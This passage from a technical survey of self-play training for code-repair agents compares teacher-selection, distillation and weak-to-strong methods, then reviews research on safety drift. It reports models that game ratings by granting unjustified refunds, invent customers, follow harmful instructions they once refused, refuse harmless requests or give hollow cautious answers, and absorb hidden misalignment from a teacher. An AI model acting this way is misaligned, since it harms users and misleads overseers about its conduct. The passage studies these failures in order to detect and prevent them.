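| A date parser crashes on leap days | 0/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | Fine-tuning, then GRPO |
| A cache returns old entries | 2/4 | 4/4 | 2/4 | GRPO |
| A scheduler freezes under load | 0/4 | 0/4 | 0/4 | Nothing |

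For the date parser, the student's first four attempts all earn the same reward, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from, so the student imitates the teacher's three repairs instead. The student then succeeds once, and that attempt gets an advantage of +1.73. For the cache, the student learns only from its own attempts, which get advantages of +1 and −1. The teacher's four successes only show that the student has room to improve.

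This loop cannot use the scheduler bug, and may never be able to. Even if the student later learned to repair it half the time, the bug would fail the second rule, because t would stay at 0 unless the teacher tried again and succeeded. The student never trains on a bug that it repairs as often as the teacher does. As it catches up, it runs out of training tasks, and any lead over the teacher has to come from skills that carry over to other problems. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that selecting tasks by the teacher's success may exclude some that the student could learn in other ways.

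The injector's reward is 1 if its bug enters either pool and 0 if the bug is valid but unused. The reward is -1 if the repository no longer runs or the damage is catastrophic, and -0.4 for most other invalid patches.

This reward makes the random failures that Wei and colleagues worried about less attractive. Suppose the injector plants a fault that makes any repair pass or fail at random. Student and teacher then have the same true success rate, and the bug qualifies for a pool at most about 36% of the time, when one model happens to do better than the other. A real bug that the teacher repairs 90% of the time and the student 30% qualifies about 95% of the time. (Both figures assume that the same four student attempts decide both rules.)

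Training made the injector's bugs easier. The share that the student repaired in all four attempts rose from 8.7% to 24.0%, and the teacher's share rose from 39.1% to 60.0%. But the bugs that the student repaired in only some attempts became more suitable. The teacher did better than the student on all 9 of them, compared with 6 of 10 for an untrained injector.

Four attempts give only a rough estimate of either model's ability. A teacher that repairs a bug a quarter of the time has a 26% chance of succeeding at least twice in four attempts. If both models succeed half the time, the bug has a 30% chance of passing the second rule, even though the teacher has no advantage.

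### What the teacher could repair

The rules came from the diagnostic on the 47 bugs that the student had not repaired in any attempt. The teacher repaired 17 of them, but only 9 at least twice, which is the standard for a demonstration.

Liang and colleagues then fine-tuned the student on teacher demonstrations for 12 steps and retested it on five bugs it had never repaired. On three of them, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so GRPO could use them. The student also solved 204 of 722 real issues, compared with 195 before. The mixed results on the three bugs suggest that a few demonstrations can make reinforcement learning possible where it had stalled, but luck may explain part of this. Even without training, a student with a 10% chance of repairing a bug on each attempt fails four times in a row 66% of the time and has mixed results on the next four attempts 34% of the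 time.

### The scores after two rounds

| Model or method | SWE-bench Pro | TerminalBench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 27.7% | 11.0% |
| Self-play alone | 29.1% | 13.1% |
| Self-play plus the teacher's repairs | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| Distillation alone | 30.8% | 9.8% |
| SWE-growth | 31.7% | 17.2% |
| Teacher | 38.5% | 42.1% |

Adding the teacher's repairs to ordinary self-play gained 0.8 points on SWE-bench Pro, and SWE-growth gained another 1.8 over that version. The two methods used the teacher about equally, with 104 and 110 repair attempts, so the second gain came from using its results differently. SWE-growth changes both how bugs are selected and how the injector is rewarded, and this comparison doesn't separate the effects of those changes.

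Before the first round, all the self-play students were fine-tuned for 12 steps on successful solutions from Kimi K3, another strong model. The distilled student apparently had no such warm-up, which weakens the comparison between self-play and distillation. Without the warm-up, SWE-growth scored 30.5% on SWE-bench Pro, slightly below distillation's 30.8%, but 15.8% on TerminalBench, well above distillation's 9.8%. The evidence that self-play adds something beyond distillation therefore comes mainly from TerminalBench, which is less like the training tasks.

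The warm-up also made SWE-growth's best scores depend on two outside models. SWE-growth led self-play with the teacher's repairs by 1.8 points with the warm-up and 1.1 points without it.

Liang and colleagues report a statistically significant advantage over self-play with the teacher's repairs on both benchmarks. However, their three seeds repeat only the evaluation, so they don't show how much the result would vary if the training were repeated. Repeating the evaluation alone gives standard deviations of 1.1 to 1.4 points on SWE-bench Pro.

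The amount of training was also surprisingly small. In round 1, the student fine-tuned on 36 records, each containing one action and the history before it. Twenty came from the teacher's repairs, and 16 were earlier successes replayed to limit forgetting. Fine-tuning took five updates, and GRPO on nine groups of attempts took nine more updates.

Those 14 updates used a learning rate of 0.00000005 and changed only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model. With the usual optimizers, each update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most, so no weight would have moved by much more than a millionth. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025), discussed below, used a rate 2,000 times higher for the same kind of adapter. It's hard to see how such small changes raised the score by 1.7 points in one round, so an independent repeat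 of the training would be especially valuable.

The run was at least cheap. The teacher processed about 57 million tokens, apparently more than half of the 98 million that all the models used. This would cost about $15 at the prices Liang and colleagues list.

### Which parts mattered

Liang and colleagues tested reduced versions of each round, starting every version from the same checkpoint. Scores are for SWE-bench Pro, then TerminalBench.

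| Version | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 28.5%, 13.8% | 30.2%, 16.0% |
| Full method | 30.2%, 16.0% | 31.7%, 17.2% |
| Fine-tuning only | 29.1%, 11.3% | 30.4%, 13.7% |
| GRPO only | 28.5%, 12.0% | 31.4%, 16.5% |
| Bugs not reselected after fine-tuning | 28.7%, 11.3% | 31.0%, 16.0% |
| Gap between two frozen models | 28.2%, 11.0% | 30.8%, 15.4% |
| All mixed groups | 29.9%, 15.2% | 31.0%, 16.3% |
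| Random mixed groups, same number | 29.1%, 14.5% | 30.5%, 16.0% |
| Mixed groups where the student did better | 28.1%, 10.5% | 29.8%, 15.5% |

The teacher's demonstrations seem to matter most at the start. GRPO alone produced no gain on SWE-bench Pro in round 1, but came within 0.3 points of the full method in round 2. By then the student succeeded often enough to learn mainly from its own attempts, although the teacher's results still determined which attempts it learned from.

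Fine-tuning alone lowered the TerminalBench score in both rounds, as distillation did, while the full method raised it. This fits the earlier evidence that imitation can damage skills outside the training tasks. But GRPO alone also lowered the score in round 1. It would be odd for two steps that each lower the score alone to raise it by 2.2 points together, so some of these differences are probably noise.

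Refreshing the selection helped in both rounds. The version that used the gap between two frozen models did worse, probably because that gap can't change as the student learns. In round 1, this version selected only 29% of the suitable bugs, and 42% of the bugs it selected were unsuitable.

Selecting bugs on which the teacher did better than the student also seems to help. It gave 1.1 to 1.2 points more on SWE-bench Pro than choosing the same number of mixed groups at random. But this rule also favours harder bugs, since a teacher is more likely to beat a student that succeeded once in four tries than one that succeeded three times. To show that the teacher's results matter beyond identifying harder bugs, researchers would need to compare the rule with a random selection of equally hard bugs.

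### Where the loop stops improving

The students of Liang and colleagues soon reached a plateau. They continued the rounds until scores on a separate development set levelled off, using three sizes of source pool:

| Source tasks | Best SWE-bench Pro | TerminalBench |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 32.0% | 17.5% |
| 400 | 32.6% | 17.7% |
| 1,000 | 33.3% | 16.1% |

With 101 tasks, the rounds after the second added only 0.3 points. Using nearly ten times as many tasks raised the plateau by 1.3 points but lowered the TerminalBench score. Doubling the attempts per bug to eight also made little difference, with scores of 32.0% and 17.4% after round 2.

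At the highest plateau, the student had closed about half of its original gap to the teacher on SWE-bench Pro, so the teacher could still solve many problems that the student couldn't. One likely reason the student stopped improving is that the injector's bugs no longer covered the skills it lacked. If so, a stronger teacher wouldn't help much unless the injector also wrote different bugs.

### Stronger teachers, similar students

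Liang and colleagues tried three teachers separately and in two combinations. With two teachers, the system used the better one's success rate on each bug.

| Teacher | Teacher's SWE-bench Pro | Student after round 1 | Student after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 38.5% | 30.2% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3.8 | 44.6% | 30.4% | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51.2% | 29.9% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 | 38.5%, 44.6% | 30.5% | 32.0% |
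| Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 38.5%, 51.2% | 30.2% | 31.4% |

A teacher 12.7 points better brought no visible benefit to the student. The strongest teacher produced the weakest student, but all five students are within a point of one another, which is too close to conclude that a stronger teacher does harm.

The selection rules may partly explain this. If a teacher repaired every bug in all four attempts, its success rate would exceed the student's on every mixed group, so the second rule would exclude none of them. A version of the loop that used all mixed groups scored 31.0% after round 2, close to the 31.1% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is far from perfect, but a stronger teacher makes the filter less selective. A stronger teacher also supplies more demonstrations, which should help, so the two effects may roughly cancel out.

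At the other extreme, Liang and colleagues used Qwen3.5-9B as the teacher, which had solved 192 of the benchmark's 731 tasks, slightly fewer than the student's 199. After one round without the Kimi K3 warm-up, the student solved 208 of the 688 tasks that all the models had completed, up from 195. A 13-task gain in one run is modest when many individual results change in both directions. Still, it shows how a teacher can help without being better overall. It only has to repair some bugs that the student can't, and the tests remove its failed repairs before they reach the student.

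### Why a better solver can be a worse teacher

In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence that a teacher's strength can be a misleading guide to choosing one. They collected about 8,100 successful solutions to command-line tasks from each of four teachers, using only tasks that all four had solved. They then fine-tuned the same two students on each teacher's set and tested them on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

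| Teacher | Teacher's score | Average turns per solution | 8-billion student | 32-billion student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 3.8 | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.7 | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 7.3 | 10.5% | 20.6% |

Claude Opus 4.6 often went straight to a solution, while DeepSeek-V3.2 looked at files and folders before changing them, then checked the result. A student that imitates a short solution may copy the commands without learning how to work out which commands a new task needs.

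To test this explanation, Yang, Tao and colleagues kept DeepSeek-V3.2's inspection steps in the text but stopped training the student to produce them. The larger student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%. They also instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to inspect the environment thoroughly before making changes. The same student scored 19.5% when trained on Claude's new solutions, up from 15.4%. So a team with a strong but terse teacher may only need to change the teacher's instructions. The new instructions also raised Claude's own success rate on the training tasks from 88.7% to 95.4%.

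When DeepSeek-V3.2 solved the same hard task several times, students trained on its shortest successful solutions did better than students trained on its longest, so longer solutions weren't better in themselves. Training on even 2,500 of its failed attempts brought the larger student to 16.1%, slightly higher than training on Claude Opus 4.6's 8,100 successful ones did. The smaller student learned little from the failures.

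This comparison leaves out every task that only the strongest teacher could solve, which removes that teacher's main advantage. In a self-play loop, those may be the tasks the student needs a teacher for. The experiment shows that a student learns more from some solutions than from others to the same task, but it doesn't show which teacher is best overall.

Something similar happens in mathematics. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compares two teachers with almost equal accuracy, 58.98% and 58.92%, one of which had learned to keep its reasoning short. With the concise teacher, the student's accuracy fell from 58.96% to 56.88%, probably because that teacher discouraged steps the smaller student still needed to write out.

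The better teacher also depends on the student's size. Li, Yue and colleagues fine-tuned students on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems, written by either a 72-billion-parameter teacher or a 3-billion-parameter one. The smallest student, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored 16.9 with the large teacher and 20.4 with the small one. A 3-billion-parameter student did about equally well with both, and a 32-billion-parameter student scored 59.5 with the large teacher and 53.0 with the small one. The 3-billion-parameter student scored 45.8 when trained on a mixture with one large-teacher solution for every four from the small teacher, about six points more than with either set alone.

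Such results don't mean a weaker teacher is generally safer. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) compares teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters and reports that, when one teacher is much better at a task, its advantage outweighs any difficulty the student has in learning from that teacher. On tasks where distillation barely worked, neither the teacher's strength nor the size gap reliably predicted the result.

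### When the teacher scores the student's own text

On-policy distillation avoids some of these problems because the student doesn't have to imitate whole solutions. But it can still fail with a stronger teacher. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through reinforcement learning and distilled it from a 7-billion-parameter model that scored slightly higher. The student lost its gains, falling to almost the same level as when they used its own earlier, weaker version as the teacher.

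The two teachers came from the same family and assigned similar probabilities to the student's text, despite their difference in size. The larger one scored higher but had no new habits to pass on, and its habits overwrote those the student had learned through reinforcement learning. Teachers with further reinforcement learning of their own were much more useful. Li, Zuo and colleagues conclude that a teacher's reasoning should be compatible with the student's, but that the teacher should also offer something the student's training didn't include.

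If the two models reason too differently, fine-tuning the student on some of the teacher's solutions first can help. Another option is to adapt the teacher to the student before distillation, as Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026) do in *TeacherGRPO*, so that they don't have to discard hard examples or use a weaker model as an intermediary. They warn that adapting the teacher by ordinary distillation destroys its reasoning ability, so the method used must also preserve that ability.

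### Learning from a weaker teacher

The idea of a weak teacher has a separate history. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) studies whether a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor without copying its mistakes. If the strong model already understands the task, imperfect supervision may be enough to bring out what it knows. A successful student should disagree with its supervisor where the supervisor is wrong.

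*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a partial theoretical basis for this by showing that, under certain assumptions, the student can outperform its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. It also warns that a student trained too long on weak supervision can overfit to the teacher's errors. SWE-growth's student had an easier task than the one in this theory, because tests had already removed most of the weak teacher's wrong answers.

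Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, take more from a weak teacher without making it a target. Their method, OPRD, compares the teacher before and after its own reinforcement learning. The difference between the two versions' next-token scores gives a direction d, of length 1, which represents what the teacher learned. The student then trains on its own attempts with ordinary rewards. If g is the change in next-token scores that those rewards call for, OPRD replaces it with

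g + λ(d · g)d,

where λ is usually 0.5. This strengthens the part of g that lies along d by half and leaves the rest unchanged.

For example, let d = (1, 0). Then g = (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.9, 0.8), so the student moves faster in the teacher's direction. If g is instead (−0.6, 0.8), it becomes (−0.9, 0.8), and the student moves away from the teacher faster because its own rewards support that. OPRD introduces this second effect gradually, since the student's early attempts are less reliable. The teacher never supplies a solution or a set of probabilities to match, so the student isn't limited to the teacher's level.

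The main tests used teachers with 4 billion parameters and students with 8 billion. Except in the first two rows, the scores are averages over five checkpoints during training, so they depend on how fast the student learns as well as on its final result.

| Model or method | Mathematics | Logic and number puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 38.7 | 44.7 |
| Student before training | 26.0 | 5.0 |
| GRPO | 39.4 | 41.8 |
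| On-policy distillation | 39.4 | 42.8 |
| OPRD | 51.9 | 55.2 |

On one type of logic puzzle, a teacher that solved only 29% helped a student solve about 88%. More fully trained teachers generally led to faster learning, so a teacher's quality mattered even though its score didn't limit the student's. The gains were smaller on tasks closer to code repair. OPRD averaged 40.1 on code generation, compared with 38.5 for on-policy distillation.

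These "weak" teachers were smaller than their students but scored higher at the start, because they had already trained on the same kind of problem. Qwen3.5-9B in SWE-growth, by contrast, was slightly worse than its student. Most of OPRD's students also had about twice their teacher's capacity and a reliable check on their answers, so reinforcement learning would probably have taken them past the teacher eventually. The teacher mainly made this faster, and the comparison doesn't count the teacher's own training.

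*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a related method that builds an artificial teacher from small models, which take little compute to train, and trains a stronger student to match it. In Park and colleagues' tests, this method averaged 49.2 over three tasks, compared with 60.8 for OPRD and 45.4 for GRPO.

OPRD can't start improving a student that always fails, because when every attempt gets the same reward, g is zero and there is nothing to strengthen. In one test with a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a stronger teacher, most groups gave no learning signal, and OPRD stayed below 20% while ordinary on-policy distillation reached 40.5%. A loop could therefore use demonstrations to get the first successes, as SWE-growth does, and switch to OPRD once some of the student's attempts succeed and others fail.

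### Testing a teacher before the run

Benchmark scores are a poor way to choose among reasonably capable teachers. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, fine-tuned five students separately on each of 11 teachers' solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems. One 7-billion-parameter student scored 52.0 after training on solutions from an 8-billion-parameter teacher that scored 82.5, but only 45.0 after training on those from a 235-billion-parameter teacher that scored 91.2. However, the weakest students had all been trained on solutions from one of the two lowest-scoring teachers.

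They propose a measure that requires no training. For every token in a teacher's solution, the student model gives a rank (1 for its most probable next token, 2 for the second, and so on) and a surprisal, which is −log of the token's probability. The rank-surprisal ratio is

(sum of the ranks) / (sum of the surprisals),

and lower is better. A token that was the student's second choice, with a probability of 10%, contributes a rank of 2 and a surprisal of 2.3, a ratio of about 0.9. A first choice with a probability of 95% gives about 20, because the student has almost nothing to learn from it. A 500th choice with a probability of 0.01% gives about 54, because it's too far from anything the student would write. The measure therefore favours solutions that are unexpected but still plausible to the student.

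Across the five students, the ratio had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with performance after training. It was also better than existing measures at choosing a teacher. However, those tests used fine-tuning on mathematics, while a repair agent also has to learn from files, commands and test results.

For a code-repair loop, a team could give each candidate teacher a few dozen bugs that the student always fails to fix, count how many the teacher repairs at least twice in four attempts, and calculate the ratio on those repairs. The best two or three candidates could then each guide a trial round. Liang and colleagues needed 2.6 hours to process 52 bugs, so a team could repeat each trial with several training seeds to see whether results differ more between teachers than between runs with the same teacher.

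## Watching for drift in behaviour and safety

Self-play rewards correct answers in mathematics and code, and nothing in the reward preserves the rest of the student's behaviour. A student can therefore improve on every benchmark its trainers watch while becoming more willing to write malware or help with fraud. A team that picks its teacher by running trial rounds will probably compare how many bugs each student can repair, and that score wouldn't reveal such a change.

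### Misevolution

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use the word "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to harmful behaviour nobody intended. They compared models before and after three kinds of self-training:

- Absolute Zero, using its published models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. The tests included HarmBench (400 harmful requests), SALAD-Bench (over 21,000) and, for the coding models, RedCode-Gen (160 requests for malicious code).
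- AgentGen, which trains a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on planning tasks in environments that a language model invented. The test was Agent-SafetyBench, with 2,000 cases.
- SEAgent, a 7-billion-parameter model that operates a computer and practises on tasks chosen to suit its current ability. The test was 140 cases from RiOSWorld, a safety benchmark for such agents.

Every Absolute Zero and AgentGen model became less safe, and SEAgent got worse in most categories of risk. After training, SEAgent carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and no longer avoided clicking on phishing sites.

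Shao and colleagues also reran Absolute Zero on two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps and tested them on HarmBench every ten steps. Safety declined gradually. The self-written training data contained nothing explicitly harmful, so a filter for harmful problems wouldn't have helped.

They suggest that safety training is often superficial and wears off easily. This is plausible for AgentGen, which started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions and refuse some of them. It explains less about Absolute Zero, because the runs they tested began from base models, which haven't had that training. Those students may instead have become better at doing what a prompt asks, even when the request is harmful.

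Safety was difficult to restore after self-play. A short phase of safety training raised one Absolute Zero model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-play. If these are shares of HarmBench's 400 requests, as the decimals suggest, the gain is 13 requests. The standard error on each rate is about 2.4 points, so the improvement is uncertain.

The largest drop in refusals that Shao and colleagues report happened without any change to the model's weights. A coding agent built on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen3 model refused 99.4% of the RedCode-Gen requests before, and 54.4% after, it collected notes on strategy from three rounds of ordinary software tasks. Telling the agent to treat the notes as references and make its own decision raised refusals to 66.9%. The result matters for self-play because some self-teachers, such as the one Zhou and colleagues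 used in ALFWorld, are given notes from the student's past attempts.

Damage from notes can also be sudden. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent's behaviour was stable for 50 rounds and then collapsed by round 60. Between those rounds, the agent granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. Checks every ten rounds found the collapse only after it had happened.

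### A supervisor that comments without answering

An outside model can monitor the self-play loop during training. *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds such a supervisor to Absolute Zero and R-Zero. The supervisor, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, reviews the proposed task, the student's plan, reasoning and output, and the results of checking the answers at each step.

For the first four, the supervisor writes a short criticism, such as that a plan contains redundant steps or that some code doesn't check its input. Its instructions forbid it to supply corrected code or a solution. For the checking results, it gets only the batch's pass and fail statistics. A language model then condenses the comments and merges them into the proposer and solver's system prompt for the following steps. The reward stays the same, so the supervisor influences training only through this prompt.

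Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex and a doctoral student outside the project check samples of these comments from three runs. GPT-5.3-Codex rated 87% to 96% of them correct. The doctoral student found that 96% to 100% did not reveal an answer or a working fix.

The main results cover three measures of safety. The first is attack success, the average failure rate on HarmBench, HEx-PHI (another set of harmful requests) and SALAD-Bench. The second is a harmfulness score from 1 to 5 that GPT-5 gives to the HEx-PHI answers. The third uses Shao and colleagues' test of reward hacking. Each case puts six invented past interactions into the prompt, three with high ratings and three with low ones, followed by a new request. In the customer-service cases, the success rate is 99.5% for refunds and 2% for explaining the company's policy. The student fails if this history leads it to do something inappropriate,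 such as giving a refund to a customer who isn't entitled to one.

This test is hard even for strong models. The models that Shao and colleagues tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, behaved unsafely in an average of 72% of cases with such histories in the prompt and in none without them.

Shi and colleagues included a control in which the student trains with fixed safety rules in its prompt but no supervisor. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate, where lower is better, and then how many of 41 reward-hacking cases the student resisted. The table leaves out the harmfulness score, which differed by at most 0.05 points between the fixed rules and the supervisor.

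| Student | Before self-play | Self-play alone | With fixed rules | With supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, coder, 3 billion | 15.6%, 22 | 24.1%, 24 | 23.5%, 23 | 22.5%, 24 |
| Absolute Zero, general, 7 billion | 20.9%, 23 | 19.7%, 15 | 19.6%, 17 | 19.1%, 19 |
| Absolute Zero, coder, 7 billion | 18.2%, 24 | 21.1%, 22 | 19.7%, 24 | 16.2%, 25 |
| Absolute Zero, coder, 14 billion | 13.7%, 30 | 15.6%, 27 | 15.0%, 28 | 13.9%, 29 |
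| R-Zero, 4 billion | 20.1%, 23 | 16.0%, 12 | 14.1%, 16 | 10.0%, 22 |
| R-Zero, 8 billion | 19.2%, 25 | 12.8%, 14 | 11.2%, 18 | 7.9%, 30 |

The supervisor's benefit is clearest with R-Zero. Resistance to reward hacking in the 4-billion-parameter student fell from 56.1% to 29.3% under self-play alone, but was 53.7% with the supervisor. In the 8-billion-parameter student, it fell from 61.0% to 34.1% under self-play alone, but was 73.2% with the supervisor. The fixed rules account for 4 of the 10 cases that the smaller student regained and 4 of the 16 that the larger student regained.

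The supervisor helped the 3-billion-parameter coder least. Self-play raised the success rate of attacks on it from 15.6% to 24.1%, and with the supervisor the rate was still 22.5%. Nearly all of the rise was on SALAD-Bench, where the failure rate went from 23.0% to 47.1%, or 46.3% with the supervisor. The same student's failure rate on HarmBench didn't change during self-play, so testing only on HarmBench would have missed the damage.

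A student can also become safer on one measure and less safe on another. R-Zero alone made both students less likely to comply with harmful requests but much more likely to follow a bad precedent. Attack success rose in the three coders and fell in the three general models. Self-play therefore doesn't seem to erode safety in every case, and its effects on behaviour depend on the student and the test.

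Supervision had little effect on the students' other skills. It gave better results than the fixed rules in all 18 safety comparisons and in 7 of the 12 comparisons on coding and mathematics. The largest loss was 2.0 points, in mathematics for the 4-billion-parameter R-Zero student.

### What 41 cases can show

With 41 cases, one case is worth 2.4 points. The standard error on each resistance rate is about 7 or 8 points, and on the difference between two rates it is 10 or 11, if the two sets of results are independent. The differences between the supervisor and the fixed rules are:

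- 12 cases for the 8-billion-parameter R-Zero student, or 29 points, which is nearly three standard errors.
- 6 cases for the 4-billion-parameter one, or 15 points, which could be luck.
- One or two cases for each of the Absolute Zero students, which is too few to mean anything.

The decline under R-Zero is better supported, because both students lost 11 cases. Most were medical and financial cases, which the students had handled well before training. The students had already been failing most of the sales and service cases.

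Shi and colleagues report averages over three evaluation runs, but this doesn't make the rates much more precise. An average of three runs could be any multiple of 1/123, yet all 24 rates are multiples of 1/41, so the runs must have agreed almost exactly. As in SWE-growth, they repeated only the evaluation, not the training.

The supervisor's instructions also describe the behaviour that the test measures. They describe reward hacking as overcompensation, such as "unnecessary freebies", and give refunding a user as an example. The supervisor looked for this even in Python exercises, and in one of its first summaries it warned of "over-compensation tendencies" in the student's code. The fixed rules forbid reward hacking only in general terms, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of ongoing feedback from the effect of more specific rules. A better control would put the supervisor's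 list of faults in the fixed prompt, and a better test would use a kind of failure that isn't on the list.

Some answers that count as safe aren't very useful. In one case, a customer asked how to buy a pair of shoes. The 7-billion-parameter student without a supervisor claimed the shoes were out of stock, offered a discount, and then invented more customers and refunded them. The supervised student asked whether the customer had questions about the purchasing process, but never explained how to buy the shoes. Another request was for a system to send emails impersonating important people. The supervised student gave ethical reminders and then wrote "By following these steps", without giving any steps. GPT-5 gave this answer the safest possible score. The answer may reflect caution, but it also looks broken.

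A student can improve its safety scores by becoming less helpful. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which adding examples of refusals to an agent's experience reduced the loss of safety but made the agent refuse too much. Any test of harmful requests therefore also needs a matching set of harmless ones, to check whether the student is refusing those too.

### How much supervision is enough

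Shi and colleagues removed each kind of comment in turn from two of the runs and averaged the change over five measures of skill and safety. Removing comments on checking results lowered the average most, by 14.3%, followed by comments on reasoning (6.2%), tasks (5.2%), plans (3.1%) and outputs (1.7%).

Pass and fail statistics surprisingly mattered most, even though they contain nothing about safety. They may help the student by showing whether its tasks are too hard or too easy. But the program that condenses the comments also uses the checking results to select programs that ran correctly, so removing the statistics may have disrupted the other feedback too. The five-measure average doesn't show whether safety or skill suffered more.

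To find out how often the supervisor needs to comment, they varied the probability f that it reviews an item. If s(f) is the average score at that probability, they calculate the gain from increasing f to f′ as

(s(f′) − s(f)) / (s(f) × (f′ − f)).

For example, if reviewing 40% of items instead of 30% raised the score from 50 to 51, the ratio would be 1/(50 × 0.1) = 0.2. The ratio peaked at f = 0.4 for the Absolute Zero coder and 0.3 for the R-Zero student, and raising f above 0.8 added little benefit. Shi and colleagues conclude that a low-to-moderate frequency gives nearly the full gain. The peak only marks where the score rises fastest, so a team should also check the scores before reducing the frequency. A stronger supervisor also helped, again with diminishing returns.

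The paper describes the added overhead as moderate because the time per training step hardly changed. However, the supervisor occupied four of the server's eight accelerators, and the student used the other four. Without the supervisor, the server could have run a second training job.

### Habits a student can inherit

The supervisor in ANCHOR is meant to prevent drift, but a teacher can also cause it. Even if the teacher is frozen, the student may gradually take on its mistakes, style and preferences.

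Yu and colleagues had several models write 1,000 requests each with no examples to start from, and the results differed markedly between models. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of request a set contains. DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 11.1, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2 scored lower. Prompts that drew on a whole existing dataset reached 29.1. A student that practises only on one teacher's problems is therefore likely to see a narrow selection of topics, shaped by that teacher's pretraining. Yu and colleagues warn that a loop can amplify biases in its starting data without immediately affecting benchmark scores.

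Training a proposer to plant bugs could also affect its behaviour outside programming. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code made it misbehave in areas unrelated to code. Wei and colleagues train a single model both to break software and to repair it. Planting a bug for practice is different from giving a user insecure code without warning, which may be enough to prevent the effect, but it would still be sensible to test such a model on requests unrelated to programming.

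### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A student can also inherit traits from data that seem unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a plain list, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Misalignment spread in the same way, through numbers and worked solutions to mathematics problems.

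A short calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and further training has shifted the teacher's weights by a small amount δ. On any input x, their outputs then differ by about J(x)δ, where J(x) describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

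ηJ(x)ᵀJ(x)δ,

where η is the step size. The part of this change that lies in the teacher's direction is proportional to

δᵀJ(x)ᵀJ(x)δ = ‖J(x)δ‖²,

which is never negative. So imitating the teacher on any input moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them, even if the input has nothing to do with the trait. A verifier that accepts only correct answers doesn't prevent this.

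The argument depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. With different base models, a shift in the teacher's weights has no corresponding direction in the student's, and Cloud and colleagues generally found no transfer in that case. The calculation also covers only one small training step, so it doesn't predict how strong a trait will become.

Later work found the effect real but fragile. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) traced it to a small number of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have produced different outputs. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly prevented the transfer, and even paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

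In self-play, the risk should be greatest when a student imitates a related model that has had extra training, such as a specialised copy of the student's own base model. Matching the teacher's full next-token probabilities can pass on a trait more directly than training on text the teacher wrote. A proposer that only writes problems is probably less dangerous, because the solver learns from its own answers. With a refreshed self-teacher, a trait that appears by accident in one round could survive into the next, though the number experiments don't show whether it would grow.

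Using a teacher with a different base model reduces this risk, but it may make the teaching less effective. Li, Zuo and colleagues found that on-policy distillation works better when the teacher's reasoning is compatible with the student's. A team that chooses a closely related teacher could also train a control student on the same kind of data, generated by an unmodified copy of the base model. If the two students then answer unrelated questions differently, the difference probably came from the teacher.

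### When to check

The team has to test the student before round 1, because otherwise it can't tell drift from a fault the student already had. It should also run the same tests on the teacher. With about 200 cases per test, the standard error on a difference is 5 points or less, so a drop of 10 points is noticeable. The team should look at the results of each test separately and read some of the answers.

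Shao and colleagues recommend testing every modified version before it goes into use and keeping earlier versions that passed, so the team can return to them. In a training loop, this means saving each checkpoint together with the agent's notes, since restoring the weights alone wouldn't undo damage from the notes.

The table includes two signs from earlier steps of the loop, reward rising without a rise in accuracy and answers growing longer, because they can appear before the student's behaviour visibly changes.

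| Warning sign | Measure | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| The student accepts more harmful requests | Refusal rate on at least two fixed sets of harmful requests | Before round 1, then every round, or every 10 steps if rounds are long |
| The student becomes cautious but useless | Share of harmless requests it answers properly | Whenever the team measures refusals |
| The student follows bad precedents | Share of cases resisted with misleading histories in the prompt | Before round 1, then every round and after any large change to its notes |
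| Reward rises without accuracy | Gap between the two on about 100 problems that people have checked | Every round, starting with round 1 |
| Answers keep growing | Average length on a fixed set of prompts | Every round, starting with round 1 |
| Problems become narrow or contrived | Variety score, share of near-copies and a sample read by a person | Every round, starting with round 2 |
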